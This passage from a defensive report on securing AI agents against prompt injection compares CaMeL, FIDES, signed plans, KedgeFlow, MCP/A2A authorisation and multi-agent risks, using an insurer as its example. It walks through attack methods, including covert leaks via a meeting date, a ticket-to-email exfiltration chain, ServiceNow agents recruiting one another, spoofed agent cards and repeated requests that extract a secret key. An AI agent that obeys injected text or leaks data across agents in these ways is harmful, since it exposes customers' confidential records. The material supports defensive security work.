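The loss of tasks may also be smaller in practice. Many of the lost tasks ask the agent to act on an untrusted document, for instance by paying the bill in a file. The benchmark counts a refused payment as a failure, but the insurer could pass the payment to an employee, as it may want to do for new payees anyway. Both groups that ran these tests were also presenting their own systems, although their results for CaMeL are similar.

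### FIDES and Microsoft's release

Costa and colleagues designed a system called FIDES to fail fewer tasks. Its planner works one step at a time and can read tool results, so it can change its plan along the way. FIDES hides data only when reading it would make the planner's context less trusted. For example, the planner might see an email's date while the body stays hidden in a variable.

If the planner needs information about the hidden text, it can send a question to a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. For example, the question could be whether the email requests a meeting, with only yes or no allowed. Such an answer is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy can let the planner act on it.

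With GPT-4o, the share of ordinary tasks completed was:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks and none against FIDES with them. FIDES did poorly on the travel tasks mainly because GPT-4o often handled the hidden variables badly. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised the travel result from 41% to 68%. Today's models are far better than either, so this kind of failure should now be rarer. However, a better model can't recover the tasks that the policy forbids, which included many of the banking tasks.

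FIDES can also use far more tokens than CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both systems to agents that operate a screen and found that the two completed similar numbers of tasks. CaMeL added 1.88 times the tokens that an undefended agent used, while FIDES added 29.6 times, because it sent the planner the full history again at every step. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) also describes such overhead as a limit on flow control when an agent has to respond quickly. For the insurer, the overhead would matter more in a live chat than in email replies.

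Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES automatically passes labels through tool calls. It applies policies before a sensitive tool runs.

A company that uses it still has to decide which data to trust. In their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The insurer can't do this, because it doesn't know where the next injection will arrive. It would have to treat every field that an outsider can influence as untrusted, even harmless-looking ones such as file names.

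### Can a hidden message get past the labels?

Bhatt and colleagues object that an attacker can defeat CaMeL's policies by hiding information in innocent-looking text. In their example, described in the previous section, an email led Alice's assistant to reveal a project's revenue to Bob by proposing a meeting on 7 May.

That trick would get past a filter that reads the draft, but CaMeL's labels don't depend on the wording. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL records each value's sources and permitted readers. In Alice's case, the quarantined model writes the draft from Bob's email and the revenue document. Bob may read the email but not the revenue document, so he isn't a permitted reader of the draft. The interpreter would refuse to send him the draft whether the text proposed 7 May or stated the revenue openly.

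The objection therefore does not apply to a policy that checks who may read the data, as long as the labels are correct. Hidden messages could still get through if the company weakens that policy.

Letting Alice override a refusal weakens this protection. If the software shows her only the draft, she will see a friendly suggestion for a meeting and approve it. The software would also have to tell her that the draft uses the revenue document, which Bob isn't allowed to read.

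A company could also make an exception for short answers, as FIDES permits. This is reasonable for blocking injected instructions, because a yes or no can't contain one. It is riskier for protecting secrets, because a secret can be as short as a day of the month, which was all Bob needed. Costa and colleagues did not use the exception in their main tests, so those results don't show how safe it is.

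An agent's behaviour can reveal information too. If it sends a routine message only when a balance is high, the recipient can tell that the balance is high even though the message contains nothing secret. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent this. CaMeL is designed to, but Garby and colleagues found gaps. For example, CaMeL labels a value when the program changes it, but leaving a value unchanged can also reveal a secret. CaMeL also retries failed programs from outside the part that tracks labels, so repeated failures could leak a secret bit by bit. Bob would find these gaps hard to use, because the planner writes its program from Alice's request alone, so he can't add steps to it.

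The labels also block legitimate replies, which is the more practical drawback. If the search returns the revenue document, Bob isn't permitted to read the draft, even if it doesn't use the revenue figure. Bhatt and colleagues' own remedy works better here because it leaves out documents that Bob may not read, so Alice gets a draft she can send. A company could filter the search this way and keep the labels for data that reaches the agent through other tools.

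### Exceptions and earlier checks

Garby and colleagues tried to close the gaps in CaMeL and recover some of the lost tasks. They designed a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that labelled data cannot influence results it shouldn't, except where a program explicitly allows it. Their agent, Randori, first tests its program on simulated tools, so it can correct mistakes before it uses real data.

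Randori's planner can also mark exceptions, which are places where the program is allowed to use untrusted data for a sensitive action. The planner must mark them before it reads any outside data, so an injected instruction can't add one. With GPT-5.2 and all checks on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL.

Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Blocking the exception stops this attack but also makes the task impossible. Garby and colleagues think flow control cannot solve such cases, because the user has told the agent to follow the document's instructions. The insurer would have the same problem if an adjuster asked an agent to pay a claim into whatever account the policyholder's email gives.

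CaMeL checks each action when the program reaches it, so it may detect a missing approval only after many other steps have run. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It builds a model of all the paths the program could take and tests each one against rules such as "no isolation of a computer without approval from the incident team". If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of that path and tries to repair the program. The insurer could use such a rule to require a phone call to the customer before any change of bank details. Because the method simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe program.

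All these results come from AgentDojo or similar tests, whose tasks are fairly well defined. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on tasks that leave more for the agent to work out. With the best defence, agents completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo and 53.4% on the new tests. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the user tells the agent to do whatever the content says instead of naming an action. "Deal with this ticket" is therefore a riskier request than "tell the customer the status of her claim". The vaguer request also gives a planner much less to build a fixed program from.

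### Giving the agent fewer choices

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety with current language models. They recommend building agents that can do less, and describe six design patterns:

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent picks from a fixed list of actions and doesn't read the results | Which listed action it picks, if the text is in the request |
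| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | The contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for that document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads untrusted text without tools | The values that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The agent writes a program, as in CaMeL, and software runs it | Values in the program, unless a policy blocks them |
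| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the agent writes its answer | Which information the agent looks up |

For a customer-service chatbot, they suggest an action selector or context minimisation. An action selector would suit the burst-pipe question well. The model would read the policyholder's message and choose "send claim status", then ordinary software would look up her claim and fill in a standard reply. An injection in her message could at worst trigger another action on the list. If no listed action can open another customer's file or change bank details, the attacker gains very little.

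The insurer would lose some of the flexibility it bought the agent for. If a policyholder asked why the surveyor ignored the damage to her floor, the "send claim status" action wouldn't answer her question, and an employee would have to. How much this matters depends on how many tickets are routine, which the insurer can check in its past tickets before choosing a design.

### Sandboxes, destination lists and short-lived credentials

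A company can also use simpler controls that don't require redesigning its agents. One is a sandbox, which can protect the rest of a developer's computer from a hijacked coding agent but can't stop the agent from misusing a channel it is permitted to use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. An attacker can make it put confidential data in a plausible message, and the sandbox will let the message through.

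Sandboxes work only if someone turns them on. The security company Sophos notes that the sandbox in the open-source agent OpenClaw is optional. OpenClaw's documentation also warns that the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary".

A list of allowed destinations stops an agent from sending data straight to an attacker's server. Both EchoLeak and the attack on GitHub's Copilot agent got around such restrictions by sending the data through a permitted service. The insurer should therefore check whether each approved site can forward a request or publish what it receives. Meta suggests a stricter rule for a travel assistant, which may visit only web addresses supplied by trusted sources, not ones it has put together itself, so that it can't hide stolen data in an address. The rule would barely restrict an agent that uses a few known services, but a research agent that has to follow new links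 could hardly work with it.

Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with them. If the keys stolen in the GitHub attacks had expired after ten minutes, the attackers would have had to use them almost immediately. Expiry doesn't stop a hijacked agent from misusing a key that is still valid, and a long task may fail halfway if the agent can't get a new one. Some tools keep credentials out of the agent's reach. Sophos describes one called nono, which keeps them out of the agent program's memory and fixes the agent's permissions when it starts. It is meant for agents on a developer's own computer, so it wouldn't protect the insurer's support agent.

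### Human approval and its limits

Asking a person to approve an action can stop harm that technical controls let through, because an employee can phone the customer or notice that a request makes no sense. But approvers can also develop the consent fatigue described in the previous section, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count tired reviewers as a safety risk in their own right. This can happen to experts too, and Willison gives the example of the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

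Suppose an adjuster reviews 60 drafts a day and one draft in 10,000 contains the result of an injection. The adjuster would see one about every 167 working days, or roughly once in eight months. After approving thousands of harmless drafts, the adjuster would have little reason to read the next one closely. Even close reading may not catch the problem, as the covert date showed.

Approval is more useful when software rarely asks for it and explains each request. CaMeL can do this because its labels show what is unusual about an action. It could send the surveyor's report to a known plumber without asking, and ask the adjuster to confirm the address only if it came from an email and matched no contact.

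Some developers are moving routine approvals from people to software. Willison reports that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, the safeguard setting from its browser test, the default in Claude Code on several plans. Its automated checks avoid the fatigue that affects human reviewers, but they can miss an attack, and an attacker may be able to practise against them. That risk may be acceptable for code changes that a developer can undo, but a claim payment is much harder to recover.

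## Passing work between agents from different vendors

CaMeL and FIDES depend on one program that tracks every step an agent takes. The insurer has no such program for a job shared between two vendors' agents, because neither vendor can see inside the other's software. The agents exchange only messages, and the agent that receives one has to decide how much to trust it.

### How the agents connect

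Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The software around the model is the client, and the connector is the server. The client gets a list of tools from the server, puts their descriptions in the model's context and forwards the model's tool calls to the server.

A second standard, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), connects one agent to another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which publishes guides to both protocols, A2A defines agent cards, tasks, messages and artifacts. An agent card is a file that lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A task is a unit of work with its own identifier and history. Messages carry text, files or structured data between the agents, and an artifact is whatever the task produces. At the insurer, the records agent's card would list claim lookups and policy updates. The support agent would open a task about the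 burst pipe, and the artifact would be the claim's status.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents cooperate without revealing their reasoning, plans or tools. Competing vendors probably wouldn't join otherwise. But the insurer can't tell from the exchange which files the records agent opened, or whose text it read, before it answered.

*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) tests orchestrators in simulated companies with up to 200 agents, based on work at the software company SAP. One orchestrator read short summaries of all the agents, picked the likely ones and loaded only those agents' full cards. Scores were lower with 200 agents than with fewer than ten, especially on simple jobs that needed one to three agents, perhaps because more of the agents resembled one another. The simulation had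 no attackers, but it shows how much an orchestrator relies on the cards, which in real use the agents' own suppliers write.

### What the protocols check

Both protocols can establish which program is calling. They say much less about what that program may do.

The July 2026 revision of MCP, announced as the largest since launch (Model Context Protocol, 2026), tightened the rules on authorisation. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the revision as turning the lessons of past failures into firm requirements. Those failures included confused deputies and servers that accepted tokens meant for other services. The specification requires a client to name the server it wants a token for, and the server to validate the tokens it receives. The gateway vendor Zuplo explains that a server also may not pass a client's token on to another service. Without these rules, a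 token that the support agent obtained for the claims handbook might also give access to the claims database.

Authorisation in MCP is optional (WorkOS, 2026), so the rules apply only where a connector uses them. An insurer that buys an "MCP-compliant" connector still has to ask whether the connector checks tokens.

An MCP client may hold logins for a dozen servers at once, so an attacker can try to make it attribute one server's response to another. Ordinary web logins rarely have this problem. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* explains that the July revision addresses it by having the client check who issued a response.

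During a long task, an agent may find that it needs another permission. Under the revised rules, the client should then keep the permissions it requested earlier, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. This stops a task from failing because a new token lacks an old permission, but access tends to grow as the task goes on, and by the end the agent may hold more permissions than any single step requires.

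The 2025 version of the A2A Protocol requires the receiving agent to authenticate every request. The credentials travel with the connection, not in the message, so injected text can't alter them. But *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that each implementation must decide what an authenticated caller may do. Unless the two vendors add something, the records agent can verify that the support agent is calling but can't tell that a stranger's ticket prompted the call.

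Since version 1.0, A2A has let suppliers sign their agent cards, and the Agentic AI Foundation describes ready-made software for signing and checking them. A valid signature shows who published the card and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the agent is safe, because a dishonest supplier can also sign its own card.

The other addition lets an agent pause a task to ask for authorisation. The request passes back along the chain of agents until it reaches someone who can decide. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the specification deliberately leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. Suppose the records agent pauses before it changes the bank details on the burst-pipe claim, and an employee approves. Vendor A's software might treat that as approval of one change, and vendor B's as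 approval of any change to the claim until midnight, and both would comply with the protocol.

### From a hostile ticket to an outgoing email

The support agent can write to customers but can't open the claims database, and the records agent can open it but can't write to outsiders. Even if the records agent accepts requests only from the insurer's other agents, an attack could run as follows:

1. An outsider submits a ticket with an injection that asks for the details of other recent water-damage claims.
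2. The hijacked support agent can't get them itself, so it opens a task for the records agent. It phrases the request in its own words, and the result looks like an ordinary question from a colleague.
3. The records agent confirms that the support agent is calling and that the support agent may ask about claims. It returns the details.
4. The support agent puts them in its reply and emails the outsider.

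Neither agent exceeded its permissions, and both would also have appeared to satisfy Meta's Rule of Two. The support agent processes untrustworthy input and communicates externally, but has no access to private data. The records agent can read and change private data, so it satisfies the rule only if the support agent's requests count as trusted input. Those requests are no more trustworthy than the tickets the support agent reads.

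Reviewing agents in pairs would reveal this path, and three agents form only three pairs. But *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a company with 200 agents would have 19,900, and some paths run through three or more agents. A more practical approach is to mark the agents that read outsiders' text, those that hold private data and those that can send something out, then look for any chain of permitted messages that connects all three kinds.

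The insurer can't cut the path, because the support agent needs claim information to answer customers. It can instead extend the earlier limit to vendor B's agent, so that this agent also opens only the current customer's records. For this to work, ordinary software has to send the customer's number to vendor B through a channel that vendor A's model can't write to.

### The ticket that recruited other agents

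In 2025, Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, found a path of this kind in Now Assist, a product from ServiceNow, which sells software for running help desks and other internal services. Now Assist agents can find one another and share work even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. Three defaults allowed this: the standard models supported discovery, agents deployed in the same channel automatically joined one team, and a newly published agent was visible to the others on its team.

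Costello created an attacker's account that could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. The attacker filed a ticket containing an injected instruction that asked for the text of a confidential ticket. An administrator then ran a categorising agent on the attacker's ticket. That agent could only read and summarise tickets, so it passed the task to a record-management agent that could also change them. The second agent copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, agents gave the attacker's account an administrator's role or sent data out by email.

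By default, the agents use the rights of whoever starts the interaction, here the administrator. Requiring both the agent and its user to have permission would therefore not have helped, because both had it. The system did not check whether the person who would see the result also had permission. The attacker could read the changed ticket but had no right to the text copied into it, so the all-participants rule that Bhatt and colleagues propose would have blocked the copy.

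The Hacker News (2025) reported that ServiceNow told Costello the system was working as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk. The company also emailed customers. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, the feature was still on by default in early 2026, and Costello argued that customers should have to opt in.

ServiceNow has a reasonable case for letting agents cooperate. Several narrow agents that work together are easier to build well than one that does everything, and each agent needs fewer permissions. The case for turning the feature on by default is weaker, because Costello found that companies often didn't realise their agents were on one team and so couldn't weigh the risk. Customers who want the feature would lose very little by having to switch it on.

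Costello told AdExchanger that only a person in the loop would fix the problem. AppOmni's own advice offers more than that. It recommends human approval for tools that change records or send email, but also separate teams, so that an agent that reads strangers' text can't find one with dangerous tools. Separate teams don't stop the injection, though they shrink what it can reach without adding to anyone's pile of approvals. (AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks.)

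ServiceNow supplied all the agents in this case, so it could have changed the defaults for every customer at once. The insurer uses agents from several vendors, so no single supplier could change the defaults for all of them.

### OMNI-LEAK: how often one injection spreads

Costello showed that one agent can draw others into an attack. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They built an orchestrator that directs two agents, one that queries a staff database and one that sends email. The database had a public table and a private one with social security numbers. Ordinary software let the database agent read the private table only when the request came from a privileged user.

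The attacker had no such privilege but could write one entry in the public table. The attack began when a privileged user asked a harmless question, such as which department a colleague worked in, and answering it brought the planted entry into the database agent's context. If the injection worked, that agent fetched the private numbers and returned them with an instruction to email them. The orchestrator then had to pass the instruction to the email agent, which had to carry it out. Naik and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the right data reached the attacker's address.

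They ran each of five models 3,000 times, with ten attacks, five harmless questions and three sizes of database. Half of the runs assumed that the attacker knew how the database was laid out. The table gives the average number of questions per leak, with the range across database sizes:

| Model used for all agents | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
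| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | One leak in 1,500 runs | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do much better against the same ten attacks. The tests with mixed models are more useful to a company that buys from several vendors. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini below it, a leak took 6 to 16 questions on average. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction before passing it up, so the suspicious wording never reached the orchestrator. With the two models swapped, a leak took at least 84 questions, and in most configurations no attack worked. If the insurer can afford a strong model for only one agent, it should probably choose the agent that reads text from strangers.

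Tests of a single agent didn't predict how agents would behave together. Naik and colleagues also tried copying the private data into the public table, an attack that needs no email agent. Putting an orchestrator above the database agent made GPT-4.1 easier to attack, with a leak every 42 to 63 questions instead of every 167 to 250. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the orchestrator had little effect on the smallest database and made attacks harder on the larger ones. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked when it worked alone, but leaked occasionally under an orchestrator. A vendor's test of its own agent is therefore weak evidence about the security of the insurer's combination of agents.

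Naik and colleagues warn that a leak rate of 1 in 500 could expose a 100-person company's data within five days. This assumes that each employee asks one question a day and that any question could trigger the attack. But only privileged users' questions can reach the private table. If ten employees had that privilege, they would take 50 days to ask 500 questions. Someone might also notice the attack before then, because the injections often made the answer wrong. On the medium database, GPT-4.1 answered 98% of questions correctly without an attack and about 64% with one.

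They conclude that access control is not enough unless someone also checks what goes into the database. But their setup lacked an ordinary control, because it checked whether the person asking was allowed to see the private numbers and not whether the person receiving the email was. A rule that lets the email agent write only to company addresses would have stopped every email leak they counted.

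### Agents that advertise themselves

In the attacks described so far, an outsider misuses agents that the company chose. In an open system where agents find one another, an attacker can also offer their own agent.

In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) describe an October test of how the text on an agent's A2A card affects whether a model chooses that agent. They copied the card of an agent that books flights, gave the copy a different address and varied its text. Two models, GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model, chose an agent for each of 106 booking tasks. When one description was positive and the other negative, the models picked the positive one about 98% of the time. They picked the shorter of two names 97% of the time and the longer of two descriptions 90% of the time.

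The 98% figure overstates the danger, because no honest supplier describes its agent in negative terms. When both descriptions had a similar tone, the models still picked the slightly more positive one 84% of the time, which is a better estimate of how often a copy would be chosen over a genuine agent. Even that figure applies only if the attacker's card is on the list of candidates. The insurer can keep it off by having an employee decide which agents the orchestrator may consider and having the software check each card's signature against that list. A company that wants its agents to find new partners by themselves can't do this, so its orchestrator would need evidence of quality other than the supplier's description.

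Qiao and colleagues also attacked groups of agents directly in a small experiment. One agent was told to keep a key secret, and a root agent passed along the user's request to reveal it. A single request failed in all five trials. When the user repeated the request up to 15 times, the agent revealed the key in three of five trials. The experiment used Llama 3 8B, an old, small model, and the attacker was the user, so the result is weak evidence about indirect injection into current agents.

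Paul and Nandy tried to cover the whole range of attacks in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (September 2026). They built a system of six agents that analyses financial documents and attacked it in 14 ways, with 50 injected texts for each. Attacks through tool results, such as a poisoned document, succeeded 43% of the time. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, attacks on the orchestrator's coordination 28%, and attacks typed in by the user 19%.

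These percentages are a poor basis for a company's planning. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and for each attack Paul and Nandy report the highest rate among the three. The overall average of 31.2% therefore combines the worst results of different models and may be higher than the rate for any one of them. The order of the categories is more informative. Attacks succeeded more often through messages between agents than through the user's own input, and those messages don't pass through a filter at the edge of the system.

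Four defences together reduced the attack success rates to between 1.2% and 4.6%, depending on the category. Paul and Nandy give the combined rate as 4.2%, but weighting their category results by the number of attacks gives about 3.2%. The most effective defence for messages between agents was having each agent sign its messages and attach a record of every contributor. This alone reduced the success rate from 31% to 2.8%.

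Signing can't explain all of that drop. A signature stops an outsider from posing as the records agent, but a hijacked records agent still has its key and will sign whatever the injection makes it write. Any protection against that must come from the attached record, and only if the receiving agent's software uses it to treat messages that draw on a stranger's document as untrusted. This extends the idea behind the labels in CaMeL and FIDES across agents, and it works only if every vendor on the path records its sources honestly.

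### Authority that travels with the task

The insurer can also build the limit to one customer into the credential that accompanies a task, and narrow that credential at every handover. If *P*₀ is what the insurer's software permits for the ticket, and each agent passes on only part of what it received, then

*P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂ ⊇ …

and no agent further down the chain can do more than the first permission allowed. The support agent might receive permission to read claim status and write one reply, both for this policyholder, and pass on only the reading part. Existing standards can already exchange a broad token for a narrower one. But the narrowing has to happen in software that the model can't influence, and vendor B's systems have to understand what vendor A's token means.

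Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, including a thief. Signed requests avoid this risk because the agent proves with each request that it holds a private key, without ever sending the key. IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), an internet draft from April that is not yet a standard, describes signed requests between agents and services in different organisations. A service can start by recognising an agent's signature and later add checks on the user or on the other company's policy. Each party can adopt the protocol separately, which helps when the insurer cannot make two vendors upgrade at the same time.

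Narrow credentials and signatures still leave the agent free to choose among the actions they allow. The remaining step is to compare each action with the original request. This is hard for a support desk because the original request is the ticket, which may itself be the attack. Signing the ticket would only prove who wrote it. The insurer therefore has to set the standard for comparison, as a rule about which actions each type of ticket may trigger.

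### A signed plan, released one step at a time

*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to make this comparison with cryptography. The paper begins with two agents that prepare a financial report. One coordinates the work and the other collects the figures, some of them from a tax database in which an attacker has hidden an instruction. The instruction ends up in the draft report, survives a human review and hijacks the coordinating agent when it opens the finished document. That agent then emails confidential data to the attacker, even though every login along the way is valid.

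In their system, an employee approves the plan before the agents start. Suppose an adjuster's plan for the burst-pipe claim has three steps: open this claim, fetch the surveyor's report, and send the decision to the address on file. Software turns each step into a block that also contains a hash of the next block. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice nobody can alter the data without changing it. With *T*ᵢ for the limits on step *i*, *H* for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data, each block is

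*B*ᵢ = *T*ᵢ ‖ *H*(*B*ᵢ₊₁)

and the last one ends in zeros. The employee signs the hash of the first block and the number of blocks. That one signature protects the whole plan, because changing the third step would change its hash, which the second block contains, and so on back to the signed value.

While the agents work, ordinary software checks the signature once, then checks one block at a time and releases that step. An agent may propose any tool call, but the call goes through only if the tool and its inputs fit the released step. An injected instruction to request another customer's claim fails because no step permits it, even if every model involved follows the instruction.

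Weng and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the system | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 69.4% → 0% | 83.3% → 75.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 69.4% → 0% | 58.3% → 58.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.4% → 8.3% | 50.0% → 44.4% |
| GPT-5 Reasoning | 0% → 0% | 69.4% → 75.0% |

The 8.3% came from a test that counts an attack as successful if the agent's answer merely mentions a certain hotel. The system controls which tools an agent uses, but not what it writes in an answer. At the insurer, if the plan let the support agent read a confidential note and then write freely to the customer, the agent could reveal the note's contents in an email without violating the plan.

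They also tested 85 cases in which the injection kept the same tool but changed an input, such as the payee of a bill. Without the system, the attack worked on GPT-4o mini every time, on DeepSeek-Chat 52% of the time and on GPT-5 Reasoning 9% of the time. The 9% understates how vulnerable GPT-5 Reasoning was, because it produced a usable tool call in only 12 of the 85 cases, and eight of those 12 were hijacked. With the system, no attack succeeded on any model.

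The signed plan in these cases already contained the correct payee and amount, so the zeros show that the software enforces a plan correctly, but not how much work it takes to write one. On a benchmark of 30 longer office tasks with no attack, the undefended agent fully completed five tasks (16.7%) and the protected agent four (13.3%). Partial scores were 32.8% for the undefended agent and 26.9% for the protected one. Under attack, the undefended agent followed the injection in six of the 30 tasks, and the protected agent in none.

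Checking a whole plan took under 1.2 milliseconds, a tiny fraction of a model's response time. But jobs under attack took about 18 times as long, because the software kept refusing steps and the agent kept replanning. An attacker could therefore slow the insurer's agents down even without stealing anything.

The system suits work whose steps can be listed in advance, and Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended agents such as research and coding assistants. The insurer could write plans for the twenty or so most common kinds of ticket and send the rest to employees. It couldn't do this for its coding agent, because the agent finds out what a fix involves only by working on it.

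### KedgeFlow and the permission that works once

A correct plan can still go wrong when an agent carries it out. Suppose an adjuster approves a payment of $8,000 on the burst-pipe claim. The records agent might change the account number after the approval. Two copies of the agent might each make the payment using the same approval. Or the bank's confirmation might get lost, and the agent might repeat a payment that had already gone through.

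*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a control plane designed for these failures. The agent proposes an exact action, and a controller checks it against the company's policy. If it passes, the controller issues a signed, single-use permission for that action with those inputs. The agent gives the permission to a gateway, the only program with the password to the target system. The gateway checks that the request matches the permission, marks the permission as used in a record that all gateways share, and only then sends the request. If no answer comes back, the permission stays used, and someone has to find out what happened before anyone issues another.

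He and Yu had up to 128 programs compete for the same permission at once. In 6,560 attempts on 82 permissions, each permission worked exactly once. When 32 calls reached the gateway with one permission, the target changed once. When the test dropped the target's response, the gateway refused the second attempt. It also refused requests with altered inputs and forged approvals.

A further test used a deliberately lax policy. The controller approved a harmful action, and the gateway carried it out exactly once, as designed. KedgeFlow guarantees that actions match the controller's approvals, so a bad payment rule would still produce bad payments. It also can't detect when two separate permissions are for the same payment, so the controller has to avoid issuing both.

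The evidence is preliminary. He and Yu ran everything on one computer, with a simulated target, scripted approvals and no language model. They did not test crashes, real business systems or two independently written versions working together. They also assume that every route to the target passes through the gateway, which is difficult to ensure across vendors. If vendor B hosts part of the customer records and its agent changes them inside vendor B's own cloud, the request never passes through the insurer's gateway.

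### Who should run the control plane

Signed plans and single-use permissions both need someone to hold the keys, write the rules and keep the logs. A model vendor could do this, as with OpenAI's Frontier, which also accepts other vendors' agents. So could the supplier of the cloud or business software that already holds the data, or a neutral provider that sells neither models nor business systems.

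Model vendors have the best view of their own agents. A2A hides each agent's reasoning from the others, so an outside control plane receives requests and results but not the injected sentence that led to them. A vendor that runs both the agent and the control plane can see all of it and might catch a hijacking sooner. OpenAI doesn't have this advantage with other companies' agents, because their reasoning is hidden from it too. The advantage also matters less for enforcement than for detection, since the gateways in both designs decide correctly without access to the model's reasoning.

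Software suppliers can argue that enforcing permissions is already their job. ServiceNow records who may read each ticket, and SAP describes a platform that coordinates more than 200 specialised agents with its own business data. An outside layer would have to keep a current copy of those permissions. But a supplier's records cover only its own product. In the insurer's case, the attack crosses that boundary, between the ticket system and the claims database.

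Conflict of interest is a strong objection to both, even when vendors act in good faith. A company that sells cooperating agents will tend to see cooperation as normal and switch it on, as ServiceNow did. If money goes missing after vendor A's agent asks vendor B's agent to change an account, and vendor A keeps the only log, the insurer has to settle the dispute with evidence that belongs to one of the parties. Neutral suppliers earn more when customers think agents are dangerous, but they gain nothing from hiding which agent was at fault.

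Lock-in would arise mainly from the rules on who may do what. Both protocols standardise how agents exchange work, so the insurer could replace vendor A's agent without much trouble. But they don't standardise these rules, so a company that has written 300 of them in one platform's format would have to rewrite and retest them to move to another. A neutral layer doesn't automatically solve this. KedgeFlow publishes its formats, but nobody has yet shown that a second, independent version can take over from the first.

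Any shared control plane is also a single point of failure. Anyone who takes over the part that issues permissions can authorise any action, and the gateways will let it through. An outage does less damage but is far more likely. If an action needs the agent, the control plane and the target system all to be working, and each is up 99.9% of the time independently of the others, the insurer should expect the action to be unavailable for about 26 hours a year, compared with about nine if it depended on one system alone. KedgeFlow is designed to block new actions when its shared record is unavailable, which is right for payments but probably too strict for questions about opening hours.

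Separate control planes avoid the single point of failure, but then nobody sees the whole path from the ticket to the email. The best compromise for the insurer is probably to let a vendor's platform register the agents, schedule their work and show how well they perform, since a mistake there does little harm and integration helps a lot. The insurer would keep the signing keys, a copy of the logs and the final check on payments and customer records in systems it controls. Then, even if Vendor A's platform failed or an attacker took it over, the platform could not pay a claim by itself.

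This takes staff who can run such systems, and a small broker with one software supplier may not have them. That broker would be much safer using the supplier's control plane, with discovery between agents switched off, than a neutral layer that nobody maintains. The insurer, which has two outside vendors and its own coding agent, could start with the payment system, because that system has few kinds of action to write rules for and its errors are the hardest to reverse.

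## What outside engineers and suppliers can reach

An insurer that keeps the final check on payments in its own systems still gives outsiders access to many other systems. For example, a consultancy's engineer may have an account in the ticket system. Outside companies also run services that process and store the insurer's prompts, files and logs. The insurer installs connectors, software packages and other components that were written elsewhere and run with an agent's permissions. An engineer's access should end with the project, but a service keeps its access until someone cancels it, and an update can suddenly change a component.

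### Accounts for visiting engineers

An engineer who builds a water-damage agent has to set up its connectors and find out why some of its answers are wrong. TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*, an opinion piece by the marketing chief of the data-software company Acceldata, also lists guardrails, review procedures and monitoring as part of the job. The work requires broad access, because diagnosing a wrong answer usually means reading the documents the agent used.

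OpenAI's *Professional services security measures*, updated in June 2026, sets fairly strict limits for subcontractors that work on customers' systems on OpenAI's behalf. The subcontractor must name everyone on the job at least 15 days before it starts and report staff changes within 24 hours. People may use the customer's systems only while they are on that list and need the access for their work. Logs must tie every privileged action to a named person or an approved service account, and the subcontractor must review all access at least every three months.

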